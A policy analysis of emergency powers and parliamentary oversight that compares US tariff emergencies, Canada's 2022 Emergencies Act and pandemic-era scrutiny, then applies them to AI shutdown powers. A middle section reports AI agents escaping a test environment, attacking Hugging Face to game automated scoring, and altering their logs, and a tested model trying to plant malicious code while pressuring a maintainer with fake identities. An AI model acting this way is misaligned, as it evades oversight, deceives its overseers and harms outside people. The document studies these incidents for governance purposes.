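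Republican leaders later extended the 2025 block to the end of January 2026. When they tried to extend it again, to 31 July, three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the extension, according to The Washington Times (2026). The next day, 11 February, the House voted to end the emergency over Canada, with six Republicans in favour. In June, PolicySoup's *H.J. Res. 72 (119th) Bill Overview*, a bill tracker, still showed the resolution waiting for the Senate.

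The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* argues that the vote is an example of why Congress struggles. Many House Republicans disliked the tariffs, but everybody expected a veto, so voting yes would annoy the president without changing anything. Within an hour of the vote, Trump was threatening the Republicans who had voted yes. The House had also just failed to override vetoes of two domestic bills that had originally passed with more than two-thirds support.

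So the veto both defeats resolutions that pass and reduces the number of members willing to vote for them, which makes the president's support look stronger than it is. This weakens the theory that an embarrassing vote restrains an executive even if it has no legal effect. Trump lost five votes on his tariffs in the Senate and House between April 2025 and February 2026, and none made him end an emergency.

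### The court that ended the tariffs

On 20 February 2026, nine days after the House vote, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 Act does not let presidents impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). The importers who sued got the tariffs struck down, which Congress had not managed in a year of votes, but the tariffs had already been in force for most of that year.

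The Court decided what the president could do in an emergency but did not decide whether an emergency existed. Diamond notes that American judges often treat that as a political question they should not answer. The emergencies could therefore continue. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* records that Trump cancelled tariffs on countries supplying oil to Cuba but kept the emergency he had declared to impose them.

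The ruling also suggests a drawback of having a court available. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Speaker, Mike Johnson, had argued that the House should wait for the judges, and members who disliked the tariffs could hope that the Court would spare them a vote against the president. Relying on the Court was reasonable in this case, but it would be unwise where the law clearly gives the president the power, since a court would then have little to strike down.

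### Forty-eight emergencies

The United States had 48 national emergencies in force in early 2026, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Trump has since declared at least one more, over the security of the electricity grid (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026). In September he renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). Twenty-five emergencies have lasted ten years or longer, by the Brennan Center's count, quoted in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*.

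Presidents used to declare about seven emergencies in each four-year term, according to a 2025 analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Almost all were declared to impose sanctions. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds only five others before 2019, all in response to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. She attributes the small number to presidents' self-restraint, and Diamond agrees. Diamond also calculates that in the first year of his second term Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside the 1977 Act as any predecessor had issued in four or eight years.

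This is the pattern to expect if the Act never restrained anyone. Its procedures stayed much the same from 1985 onwards, while the number of emergencies depended on who was president. Earlier presidents may still have held back partly because they did not know how Congress would react, and the failed override of 2019 may have shown their successors that they had little to fear.

Most reformers want emergency declarations to lapse unless Congress approves them. In June 2026 Chip Roy, a Republican congressman, proposed the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require that approval. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026), written with Joshua Braver, also calls for short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by the courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

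If emergencies lapsed without congressional approval, a president could not use a veto to prolong one, because Congress would not need to pass anything to end it. The reform would be hard to pass, since Trump would almost certainly veto it too. It should be easier to attach such a limit to a new power, such as one created by the AI Kill Switch Act or a similar bill, because a president who wants the power has a reason to sign the limit with it.

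### Canada's stricter law

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 already works this way. It replaced the War Measures Act, which the government had used in 1970 to arrest hundreds of people without charge after separatists in Quebec kidnapped two officials. The cabinet may declare an emergency only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that one exists and no other law can deal with it effectively. Parliament then has several ways to respond:

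- Within seven sitting days, the government must ask both Houses to confirm the declaration. If either refuses, it ends that day.
- A declaration of a "public order emergency" expires after 30 days unless the cabinet extends it, which again requires both Houses to agree.
- Ten senators or 20 MPs can force a debate on ending it early.
- A joint committee with members from each recognised party reviews how the government uses the powers. Orders too sensitive to publish go to this committee, whose members swear an oath of secrecy, and it can change or cancel them.
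- The government must set up an inquiry within 60 days of the emergency's end, and the inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days.

The prime minister cannot veto any of this. The committee's power over secret orders goes further than anything in the British cyber security bill.

### Nine days in February 2022

No government used the Act for 34 years. Then, in late January 2022, lorry drivers and their supporters, calling themselves the Freedom Convoy, blocked the centre of Ottawa to protest against Covid-19 rules. Others blocked border crossings. The prime minister, Justin Trudeau, led a minority government, so he needed another party's votes to win in the Commons.

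- **14 February:** The cabinet declares a public order emergency.
- **15 February:** Regulations ban certain protests, let the authorities require tow-truck companies to help, and order banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order.
- **17 February:** MPs begin to debate the declaration.
- **18 February:** Police start clearing Ottawa. The Commons cancels its sitting because the operation is taking place around the building.
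- **20 February:** Police have cleared most of the streets.
- **21 February:** The Commons confirms the declaration by 185 votes to 151, with support from the left-wing New Democrats. Trudeau says that the emergency is not over.
- **22 February:** The Senate begins its debate.
- **23 February:** Trudeau revokes the declaration, saying that ordinary laws are now enough.

By the time Canadian MPs voted, the police had done most of what the government wanted the powers for, and banks had frozen more than 200 accounts. The vote decided whether the government could keep the powers for the rest of the 30 days. Canadian MPs were still better placed than British MPs, who waited 39 days for a debate during the first lockdown.

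### Did the Senate make the difference?

The timing is suspicious. On Monday Trudeau told MPs and the public that the powers were still necessary because protesters might return. On Wednesday he gave them up while the Senate was still debating them. Most senators belonged to no party he could instruct, and several had criticised the declaration in their speeches. A defeat would have ended the emergency immediately and made the first use of the Act look like an abuse.

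The cabinet may also have ended the emergency for ordinary reasons. The streets stayed clear on Monday and Tuesday, so the risk that Trudeau had described was shrinking. The New Democrats had said that they would withdraw their support once the powers were unnecessary, and a minority government had to take that seriously. The Act also requires a cabinet to have grounds for an emergency for as long as it lasts. No published cabinet document settles why the cabinet acted.

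The Senate debate probably brought the decision forward by some days. Even if it did not, the law meant the government had to defend its nationwide power to freeze bank accounts in two chambers within nine days, and ministers knew this when they declared the emergency.

### The committee, the inquiry and the courts

Every other check reported after the emergency had ended.

| Check | Time after the declaration | Conclusion |
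|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 7 days | Declaration confirmed |
| Senate | No vote | Cabinet revoked it first |
| Parliamentary review committee | First met after 4 weeks | Too late to affect any order |
| Public inquiry | 1 year | Legal test met |
| Federal Court | 23 months | Unreasonable and unlawful |
| Federal Court of Appeal | 23 months later | Ruling upheld |

Both Houses had to agree to set up the review committee, and they did not do so until March. The committee therefore never had the chance to use its power to cancel a secret order. If a law relies on such a committee to act within days, the committee needs to be in place beforehand.

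Paul Rouleau, an appeal court judge, led the inquiry, formally the Public Order Emergency Commission. He held six weeks of public hearings in the autumn of 2022 and questioned Trudeau, senior ministers and police chiefs under oath. His staff obtained internal messages that no MP had seen during the Commons debate. In one, sent on the day of the declaration, the head of the federal police told a minister's office that police had not yet used all their existing tools. The government withheld its legal advice on whether the protests met the Act's definition of a threat to security.

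Rouleau reported on 17 February 2023. He concluded, with some reluctance, that the cabinet had met the legal test, and added that reasonable and informed people could disagree. He blamed the crisis largely on police failures and poor cooperation between levels of government. He also criticised the account freezes because people had no clear way to get their accounts unfrozen.

The judges disagreed with him on the main point. *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act* (Mach, 2026) reports that in January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled on four lawsuits and found that the government had acted unreasonably. Mosley wrote that he might have agreed with the decision if he had been at the cabinet table, but that he changed his mind after hearing the legal arguments.

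On 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld his ruling, holding that the cabinet had exceeded its legal authority and infringed the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable search. The finding on unreasonable search concerned the rules for sharing financial information and freezing accounts, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026).

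Rouleau and the judges mostly agreed on the facts. They disagreed about how serious and how national a threat had to be, and about how far to trust the cabinet's reading of the law. The Act takes its definition of a security threat from the law on Canada's intelligence service. That definition refers to serious violence, and the service had not found a threat of that kind. Police outside Ottawa had also cleared blockades using ordinary law.

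Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* points out that courts in countries with a British legal tradition have usually deferred to governments that declare emergencies. The Canadian rulings are therefore unusual, and they will make it harder for a future cabinet to claim that a disruptive protest meets the test. But the ruling may not last, because the government has asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal, according to *Carney government asks Supreme Court of Canada to overturn Emergencies Act ruling* by the Canadian Constitution Foundation, one of the groups that sued.

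MPs who supported the government in 2022 can therefore cite the inquiry, while those who opposed it can cite two courts. The official answer on whether the emergency was lawful changed after a year and could change again after five years. The short deadline for a vote was the check that mattered for the people whose accounts the banks froze.

### What comparative studies found during the pandemic

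The American and Canadian cases together involve four or five governments. The pandemic let researchers compare many more governments, because almost every country gave its executive new powers within a few weeks.

*The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) reports the most optimistic result. Ginsburg and Versteeg surveyed more than 100 countries in the first months of the pandemic to test Posner and Vermeule's claim, made about the United States, that legislatures and courts hardly restrain an executive in a crisis. They found that legislatures had supervised governments and, in many countries, written new laws for the crisis. Courts had intervened, and regional governments had resisted national ones. They concluded that the usual theory is based on security crises, where the executive has secret information that others lack, and may not apply to a pandemic.

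Bolleyer and Salát reached a gloomier conclusion about parliaments. They studied how far the legal choices of six European governments (France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) reduced parliament's formal ability to constrain ministers' rules from January 2020 to spring 2021. Parliaments lost more power where the executive was united, without coalition partners or other internal rivals to slow it down. Many scholars had expected populist governments to weaken parliaments most. Bolleyer and Salát defined populism by ideology rather than by a leader's style, so they counted Britain's Conservatives as non-populist.

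These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies would score the same event differently. When the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, it took part in governing the crisis by writing a new law, which Ginsburg and Versteeg would count as legislative involvement. It also lost control over some rules by giving ministers the power to make them, which Bolleyer and Salát would count as a weakening of parliament.

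The two studies also used different baselines. Ginsburg and Versteeg compared governments with a theory in which the executive faces almost no constraint, so any sign of resistance was evidence against the theory. Bolleyer and Salát compared each parliament with its own position before the pandemic, so they counted any loss of power. They also covered a longer period, including the second wave, when ministers had been ruling by regulation for a year.

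A third study, *Governments and parliaments in a state of emergency*, helps to explain the variation between countries. It covers six parliamentary democracies from 2020 to 2022. In Canada and Germany the executive gained little or no power over parliament, while in France, Israel, Italy and the United Kingdom it gained more as the crisis went on. The study's partial explanation is that governments that already dominated their parliaments before the pandemic extended that dominance during it. Six countries are too few to prove this, and findings on Germany differ. Bolleyer and Salát found that its upper house, the Bundesrat, had lost particularly heavily in the legal reforms.

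The same habit probably explains part of Canada's record in 2022. The government had no majority in the Commons and could not rely on party discipline in the Senate, so it could have lost the votes required by the Emergencies Act. Had it held an 80-seat majority like Boris Johnson's, the Commons vote would have been a formality, and only the Senate would have been a real obstacle.

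## Does this evidence apply to fast-moving AI incidents?

Canadian MPs voted a week after their government declared an emergency, when the police had already cleared most of the streets. An AI incident may be over even sooner. Two incidents in July 2026 left detailed public records, and the main events of each took less than a week. No minister used an emergency power in either, so they cannot show whether oversight restrains the use of such powers. But the records show how much a minister could have known at each stage, and therefore how much a report to Parliament could have contained.

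### Two incidents in July 2026

The larger incident began when OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing several models on cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been impossible to solve. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human involvement. They got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

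The main part of the attack began on 8 July, and the peak came between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*), and made the attack public on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

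The other incident happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents attempting a cybersecurity exercise acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some misuse filters. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

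| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main events | 8–13 July | 25–28 July |
| The organisation finds out | 20 July | 28 July |
| The public finds out | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (who did it) | 4 August |
| Full account of what happened | 26 August | 4 August |
| Detailed analysis of why | 26 August | 23 October |

MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) dates AISI's first public statement to August, and AISI dates its later analysis to 23 October.

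The attack on Hugging Face was fast, but OpenAI's failure to notice it delayed the response more than the attack's speed did. The company later accepted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### What a minister could have reported after seven days

The last-resort clause that MPs debated in June would require a minister to report a shutdown to Parliament within seven days, with reasons. AISI published its first account seven days after discovering the incident, so that account is a good guide to what such a report could contain.

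AISI had run the exercise 122 times across seven models. Agents went beyond their task in 10 runs, and staff counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The investigation had found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had also identified some contributing causes, such as a mistake in the instructions that made the task look impossible in some runs.

After a week, AISI did not know how likely the behaviour was in other settings, or whether the model had understood that its targets were real. The fuller analysis took 87 days. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real and unrelated person. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the model's conduct severe.

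A minister would need that later finding to decide whether to lift an order. The evidence available after seven days could have justified switching a system off, but it was not enough to tell whether the system was safe to switch back on.

AISI was also in an unusually good position, because it had run the tests and held all the records. A minister reporting on the OpenAI incident would have known much less. When Hugging Face announced the attack, no government could have ordered the right shutdown, because nobody had yet traced the attack to OpenAI. If a minister had acted on 21 July, when OpenAI admitted responsibility, the report would have been due on 28 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was still investigating on 24 July and would not say when it would publish a full account, and that it added seven bullet points to its original announcement on 29 July.

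The minister might also have given Parliament the wrong explanation. Press reports commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the agents' records and found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could get those answers accepted. They published this on 26 August, 29 days after the report would have been due.

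Even a thin early report would be useful, because it would record the minister's beliefs before anyone could change the story. A later inquiry could compare that record with the evidence. But Parliament would need a second report once investigators had finished, and the clause does not require one.

### How Parliament found out

The Commons began its summer recess on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, according to UK Parliament's *Recess dates and non-sitting periods*. The Lords planned to rise on 23 July, and both Houses were due back on 1 September, as Westminster Brief's *Arrangement of Business* records.

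Three days after that return date, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asking what incident reporting rules existed and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The first ministerial statement to MPs about the incidents came on 7 September, 48 days after OpenAI's admission. It was in writing, so MPs could not question the minister as he made it.

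In that statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described the incidents in general terms. He told MPs that existing best practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them, and that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. If both claims are true, the official standards fall well short of best practice, and the government's own testing body was among the organisations that failed to follow best practice. A committee could have pressed him on this within minutes.

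Committee hearings took longer to arrange. On the same day, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI that the institute had still not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one in July. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the hearing held on 13 October, 12 weeks after OpenAI's admission. MPs heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of four AI companies about that evidence, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials.

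An emergency-power report would not have sped any of this up, because ministers had given no order to report on. Such reporting duties apply only when a minister acts. If a minister wrongly leaves a dangerous system running, Parliament receives no report, which may make inaction look like the safer choice for the minister.

### A shutdown on the first day of a recess

If a minister orders a shutdown on the first day of a 40-day recess, both Houses return on day 41. The rule that applies almost entirely determines what Parliament can do and when.

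| Rule | First document | First debate | Order lapses if Parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report within seven days | By day 8 | None required | Never |
| Debate "as soon as reasonably practicable" | None required | Day 41 or later | Never |
| Approval within 28 days, not counting recess | The regulations, within days | Any time up to day 68 | Day 68 |
| Civil Contingencies Act | The regulations, within days | By about day 6 | About day 8 |

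The last-resort clause combines the report and the debate. MPs would probably have the minister's reasons by day 8, but could not question anyone in the chamber for another month unless the government chose to recall them.

Even the report could be delayed if the House of Commons is not sitting. The standing orders let ministers lay regulations and command papers (documents the government presents in the monarch's name) on non-sitting days, but other papers that an Act requires normally have to wait for a sitting day. A minister could probably meet the deadline by issuing the report as a command paper, but adding a sentence to the clause would settle the matter.

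If the minister imposed the shutdown through regulations rather than a direction, the 28-day rule would apply, and the 28 days would run from day 41 to day 68. A minister would have had even longer under the real calendar for 2026, because the cyber security bill would also have stopped the count for the party conferences. For regulations made on 17 July, 15 of the 28 days would have fallen in early September, before the Commons left again, and the other 13 would have begun on 12 October. The regulations could have stayed in force without a vote until 24 October, their hundredth day.

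Only the Civil Contingencies Act would force a vote in the first fortnight. If the minister laid the regulations on day 1, both Houses would have to meet by about day 6 and approve them by day 8. Approved regulations would still expire after 30 days, so a minister who wanted to keep a system off for the whole recess would have to recall Parliament again. This is demanding but possible, as the Saturday recall over British Steel showed.

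These dates would not have affected the response to either July incident in its first hours, but they matter for how long an order lasts. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company halted some of its training after the attack. If a minister had ordered a two-week halt at the start of the 40-day recess, it would have ended on about day 15, before any debate except the one under the Civil Contingencies Act. If the minister had kept the order in force, MPs would first have debated it after almost six weeks, when customers might already have moved elsewhere.

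### How AI differs from earlier emergencies

In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), officials warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. UKTN (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre, also warned that detecting incidents after the fact would not be enough.

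Speed weakens parliamentary oversight less than one might expect, because legislators have never controlled the first hours of an emergency. After the Birmingham pub bombings, for example, Parliament oversaw what ministers did over the next 26 years. A fast decision may leave less evidence, though. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a peer saying in the Lords on 16 June that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. An order made that quickly may come with few official submissions and little legal advice, the kinds of papers that helped Canada's inquiry reconstruct a decision made over several days.

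#### Better records, in the companies' hands

Records of the incident itself may be much better than in earlier emergencies. METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning, and AISI could replay the scenario and change one detail at a time. Investigators might be able to test whether an AI system would have gone on to do harm if the minister had left it running. That would give Parliament a kind of evidence it has not had in earlier emergencies, since nobody can rerun March 2020 without a lockdown.

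Investigators cannot simply trust the records, because some of the agents in the OpenAI incident tried to alter the logs of what they had done. Companies also hold the records. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood their material voluntarily and asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Anthropic had its Claude model review 9.2 million transcripts from past tests to find similar incidents, and MPs have no easy way to check a search of that size.

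The telecoms orders were secret too, but the intelligence agencies held most of the evidence, and a court could make them hand it over. In an AI emergency, ministers may depend on what a company chooses to tell them, unless they have already used the proposed power to inspect the company. If the company's account is wrong, even an honest minister's report to Parliament will be wrong.

#### Who understands the evidence

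MPs are not AI experts, just as they were not epidemiologists in 2020. They seldom used the committee reports they had during the pandemic, so a lack of expertise is at most part of the explanation. In AI, though, much of Britain's public expertise is inside the government. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs on 12 October that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists. If AISI advised a minister to shut a system down, MPs who asked AISI to help them judge the order would be asking it to assess its own advice. They would need outside experts, and only a few organisations have done this kind of work.

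#### Systems run from abroad

A British minister could not have ended the OpenAI incident with a shutdown order, because the incident began in an American company's internal tests. Terrorism and disease also cross borders, but ministers could still detain a suspect or close a pub in Britain. When a model runs abroad, ministers can usually only stop British organisations from using it, and Parliament can examine only that restriction.

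The government's technical knowledge also depends on cooperation. Narayan said ministers had been working with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. Without that access, ministers and the MPs who scrutinise them would be less able to judge whether a foreign model was dangerous.

#### Wrong orders and how to undo them

A mistaken shutdown could do serious damage within hours. In its evidence on the cyber security bill, PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, argued that the bill did little about this danger. It did not require operators to have a tested way of disabling an AI system before a crisis, or a fallback for when the system was off. PauseAI UK pointed out that an operator without a fallback has a reason to keep a compromised system running. A minister who expects a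 shutdown to cause a blackout also has a reason to leave the system on.

On the other hand, an operator can often switch a system back on quickly, whereas nobody can give back a month spent in detention or under lockdown. A later vote to end an unjustified order would therefore restore most of what people had lost, if it came soon enough. But after a few months, a hospital that had replaced a banned model with another supplier's would be unlikely to change back. Early review therefore matters more for AI orders than for many earlier emergency measures, and the calendar above shows how easily it could be late.

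### Visible shutdowns and quiet restrictions

Many people would notice if a minister closed a large data centre. Banks and online shops would lose services, their lawyers would look for a way to challenge the order, and constituents would write to their MPs. These conditions resemble those of the lockdowns, so the evidence from Covid-19 is a reasonable guide to this kind of order.

The telecoms orders are a better guide to a restriction on one model in one company, such as the vendor-related directions Martin described. Customers might notice only that a feature had disappeared, so they would not form an angry group.

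This gives ministers a reason to prefer quiet orders, which would spare them the debate and business complaints that a shutdown would bring. Quiet orders might sometimes be the right choice, since they cause less disruption. But an oversight system that required much more explanation for shutdowns than for restrictions would be strictest about the measures the public was already watching.

Complaints after a shutdown would also be one-sided, because companies would know how much business they had lost, but nobody would know that they had escaped an attack. MPs who relied on complaints would mostly hear that the minister had gone too far, even when the order was right. The technical evidence would be especially valuable here, since investigators might be able to use it to show what the system had been about to do.

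### When incidents keep happening

Most British emergency powers are written on the assumption that emergencies are rare, but several AI incidents came to light in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's review found four in its own tests, not counting the AISI incident, and all four arose in exercises that one partner had built and mistakenly connected to the open internet. All of these incidents were test failures rather than attacks on hospitals or power stations, and better security might prevent most of them. Even so, if a minister gave an order after one incident in ten, there could soon be several reports a year.

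The first such report would probably get wide press coverage, but Congress might not debate later ones. It hardly ever discusses the sanctions emergencies that presidents renew each year.

AI adds another reason for temporary restrictions to stay in place. Ministers find it hard to argue that a flood emergency continues once the water goes down. But AI systems keep getting more capable, so a minister could truthfully say each year that the danger was greater than when the restriction began. The model that caused the incident might be obsolete by then, but a restriction on its supplier could easily still be in force.

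Frequent incidents could also improve oversight. A committee that had examined five shutdowns would know what to ask about the sixth, and could compare how long each order lasted and how often the suspected cause was right. This would require ministers to report on each order in the same form and update the report once investigators knew the cause.

### What the government planned in October 2026

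In September the government committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes that Computer Weekly likened the response capability to "AI first responders".

On 12 October, Narayan added that when AI agents cause serious harm, the government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain it and support those affected. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department responsible for digital policy were developing the plans with the government. He called these "the first steps". The government was also considering how operators could identify and report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance handles wider work on AI risks and reports to the Prime Minister.

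Under these plans, a response team that collected evidence from the first hour could give the minister a firmer basis for an emergency order than a company's blog post, and give Parliament better evidence to review afterwards. Near-miss reports could also reveal dangers in cases where ministers had decided not to act. Narayan promised to keep the House updated but gave Parliament no defined part in the response. The plans were still at an early stage, and it would be much easier to add a role for a committee now than during the first serious incident.

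Parliament's routine reviews of the new cyber security law may also be too slow. The bill that MPs examined in January 2026 required the Secretary of State to report on how the law was working at least every five years. PauseAI UK told MPs that the limit should be two years, citing AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. By May, AISI had shortened its estimate to five months.

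If a five-month doubling continued, the tasks would become about 28 times as long in two years and about 4,000 times as long in five. We can't count on the trend lasting that long, and longer tasks do not translate directly into greater danger. But the estimate that PauseAI UK gave MPs was out of date within four months, so a law that ministers reviewed in 2027 might be very poorly suited to the technology of 2032.

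PauseAI UK also proposed extra reports whenever AISI found that AI capabilities had changed enough to warrant one. Ministers would have had a year to publish the criteria for such a change, and another year to write the report once AISI judged that the criteria had been met. The first extra report could therefore have arrived two years after the rules began, no sooner than the ordinary one.

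## Which kinds of later scrutiny work best, and at what cost?

More frequent reports would do little on their own, because ministers can safely ignore a report that nobody questions. Several other kinds of scrutiny have achieved more, but all have drawbacks. The best test of each kind is whether it made a government change a measure it wanted to keep, and how soon.

### New Zealand's opposition-led committee

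On 25 March 2020, just before a national lockdown, New Zealand's Parliament adjourned for four weeks. All parties had agreed to set up an Epidemic Response Committee to question the government during the adjournment. Most of its 11 members came from parties outside the government, and Simon Bridges, the leader of the opposition, chaired it. Unlike most of the Parliament's committees, it could summon people and documents. New Zealand had never had such a committee in an emergency, even during the influenza epidemic of 1918 (McKinnon 2020, *The Epidemic Response Committee in historical context*).

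The committee first met six days later, whereas Canada's review committee took four weeks. It sat by video three days a week, live on television and online. According to RNZ's *Looking back at the Epidemic Response Committee* (2020), each day had a theme, and an expert often briefed members before they questioned ministers. In *Assessing Parliament's Response to the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2021), Hellyer, a parliamentary clerk, judged these hearings more informative than ordinary question time. Hellyer also cites a survey in which a quarter of New Zealanders had watched or listened to a committee since the lockdown began, six times the earlier figure.

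Hellyer concedes that the committee's effect on policy is hard to measure. The best examples come from MPs' speeches in the New Zealand Parliament's *Business of Select Committees* (2020). The Prime Minister had said that police would check on people arriving from abroad within three days, but the police commissioner told the committee that they were not doing so. The opposition MP Paul Goldsmith said this testimony embarrassed the government into acting. Another opposition MP, David Seymour, credited the epidemiologist David Skegg's evidence with a "massive shift" in the government's approach to testing.

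Both men were praising a committee that their own side ran, and the government might have expanded testing anyway. But Michael Wood, a Labour MP who wanted to close the committee, agreed that it "basically did work well". If Goldsmith was right, the committee corrected a failure within weeks, during the emergency, which none of the British reports on the Coronavirus Act did.

The committee had less success obtaining documents. Its members doubted that the lockdown was legal, but the Attorney-General would not show them the government's legal advice. They issued a summons for it, and the dispute overshadowed some of their other work. The High Court later ruled that the requirement to stay at home had been unlawful for its first nine days. *Epidemic Response Committee needed now more than ever*, a statement from Seymour's party, ACT, claims that the committee exposed the legal weakness and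 led the government to pass a new law. The government said it passed the law because the old one was too inflexible for a gradual reopening.

Parliament resumed on 28 April, and the government soon told ministers to decline the committee's invitations. On 26 May the government used its majority to close the committee after 24 meetings. Ministers said the committee had existed only to fill a gap, while the opposition wanted it to keep meeting weekly until the restrictions ended. Newshub's *Simon Bridges accuses Government of wanting to 'get rid' of COVID-19 Epidemic* (2020) quotes a Labour MP who said Bridges had "tarnished" the committee by using it as a platform. A committee led by the opposition will always invite that complaint, and answering its questions takes up ministers' time during a crisis.

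In 2021 the opposition asked for the Epidemic Response Committee back, complaining that Labour members of the ordinary health committee had blocked opposition questions (Scoop's *National Calls For Epidemic Response Committee To Return*). Hellyer proposes a permanent rule that would create such a committee, with an opposition majority, whenever a government invokes certain emergency powers. Ministers would then have to change the rules to stop it from meeting or close it early.

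### Orders that lapse

New Zealand also made its later Covid-19 orders lapse after 60 days, or ten sitting days if that was longer, unless the House approved them. From December 2020 the House could not vote on an order until its Regulations Review Committee had reported on it or run out of time to do so. An opposition MP chairs this committee by convention. The committee examined 97 orders between November 2020 and December 2021 and wrote to the minister with concerns about 27 of them (Gordon 2024, *Parliamentary scrutiny of COVID-19 legislation*).

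Ministers often fixed the problems. One early order left it unclear whether a church service was a gathering, with a limit of 10 people, or a service, with a limit of 500. The minister amended it after the committee asked. The committee also objected that an order on testing travellers let an official decide which countries it covered. The minister defended this at first, but when the committee wrote again, he said such arrangements would be reviewed for a possible amendment bill. In the approval debate, he accepted that the committee had a point and promised to amend the order. So the vote gave him a reason to settle the argument.

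Gordon works for Parliament, and the MP who presented the paper had introduced the Covid-19 law as Attorney-General, so neither was detached. The committee checked only whether orders were lawful and clear, not whether they were wise. It improved orders that ministers kept, but there is no sign that it made them abandon a policy.

In March 2020 the Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, declared an "epidemic situation of national scope", which gave the government special powers until the Bundestag lifted it. Under a law passed in March 2021, the declaration would instead lapse unless the Bundestag confirmed it at least every three months. Members did so in June and again in August, by 325 votes to 253, according to PTA IN LOVE's *Epidemische Lage verlängert* (2021), an article on a pharmacy trade site.

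After a general election in September, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats began to form a new government and decided to let the declaration lapse on 25 November. By then the fourth wave was producing more than 50,000 new cases a day, according to the parliamentary weekly Das Parlament.

The Bundestag's *Folgeregelungen anlässlich der Aufhebung der epidemischen Lage beraten* (2021) summarises the debate two weeks before the deadline. Ralph Brinkhaus, who led the Christian Democrats, accused the three parties of refusing to face reality. Marco Buschmann of the Free Democrats replied that the old rules could not stay unchanged because a Bavarian court had struck down a curfew as disproportionate. Sebastian Münzenmaier of the far-right AfD called the change a fraud because most restrictions would continue under another law.

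He was partly right. The replacement law let the 16 states keep requiring masks, distancing and proof of vaccination or testing until 19 March 2022. Measures already in force could continue until 15 December, according to Bundesgesetzblatt (2021), the federal law gazette. A state parliament could restore many of the stronger powers for its own state, but its decision would also lapse after three months unless the parliament voted again. The Bundestag passed the law on 18 November. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Infektionsschutzgesetzes und weiterer Gesetze* (2021) records that the upper house agreed the next day, six days before the declaration ended.

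On 2 December, federal and state leaders described the situation as very serious and announced tougher measures (Bundesregierung, *Maßnahmen zur Bewältigung der Corona-Pandemie*, 2021). The Bundestag widened the states' options again on 10 December. Germany spent part of its worst wave so far changing the legal basis of its response, and nobody can say how many infections that caused.

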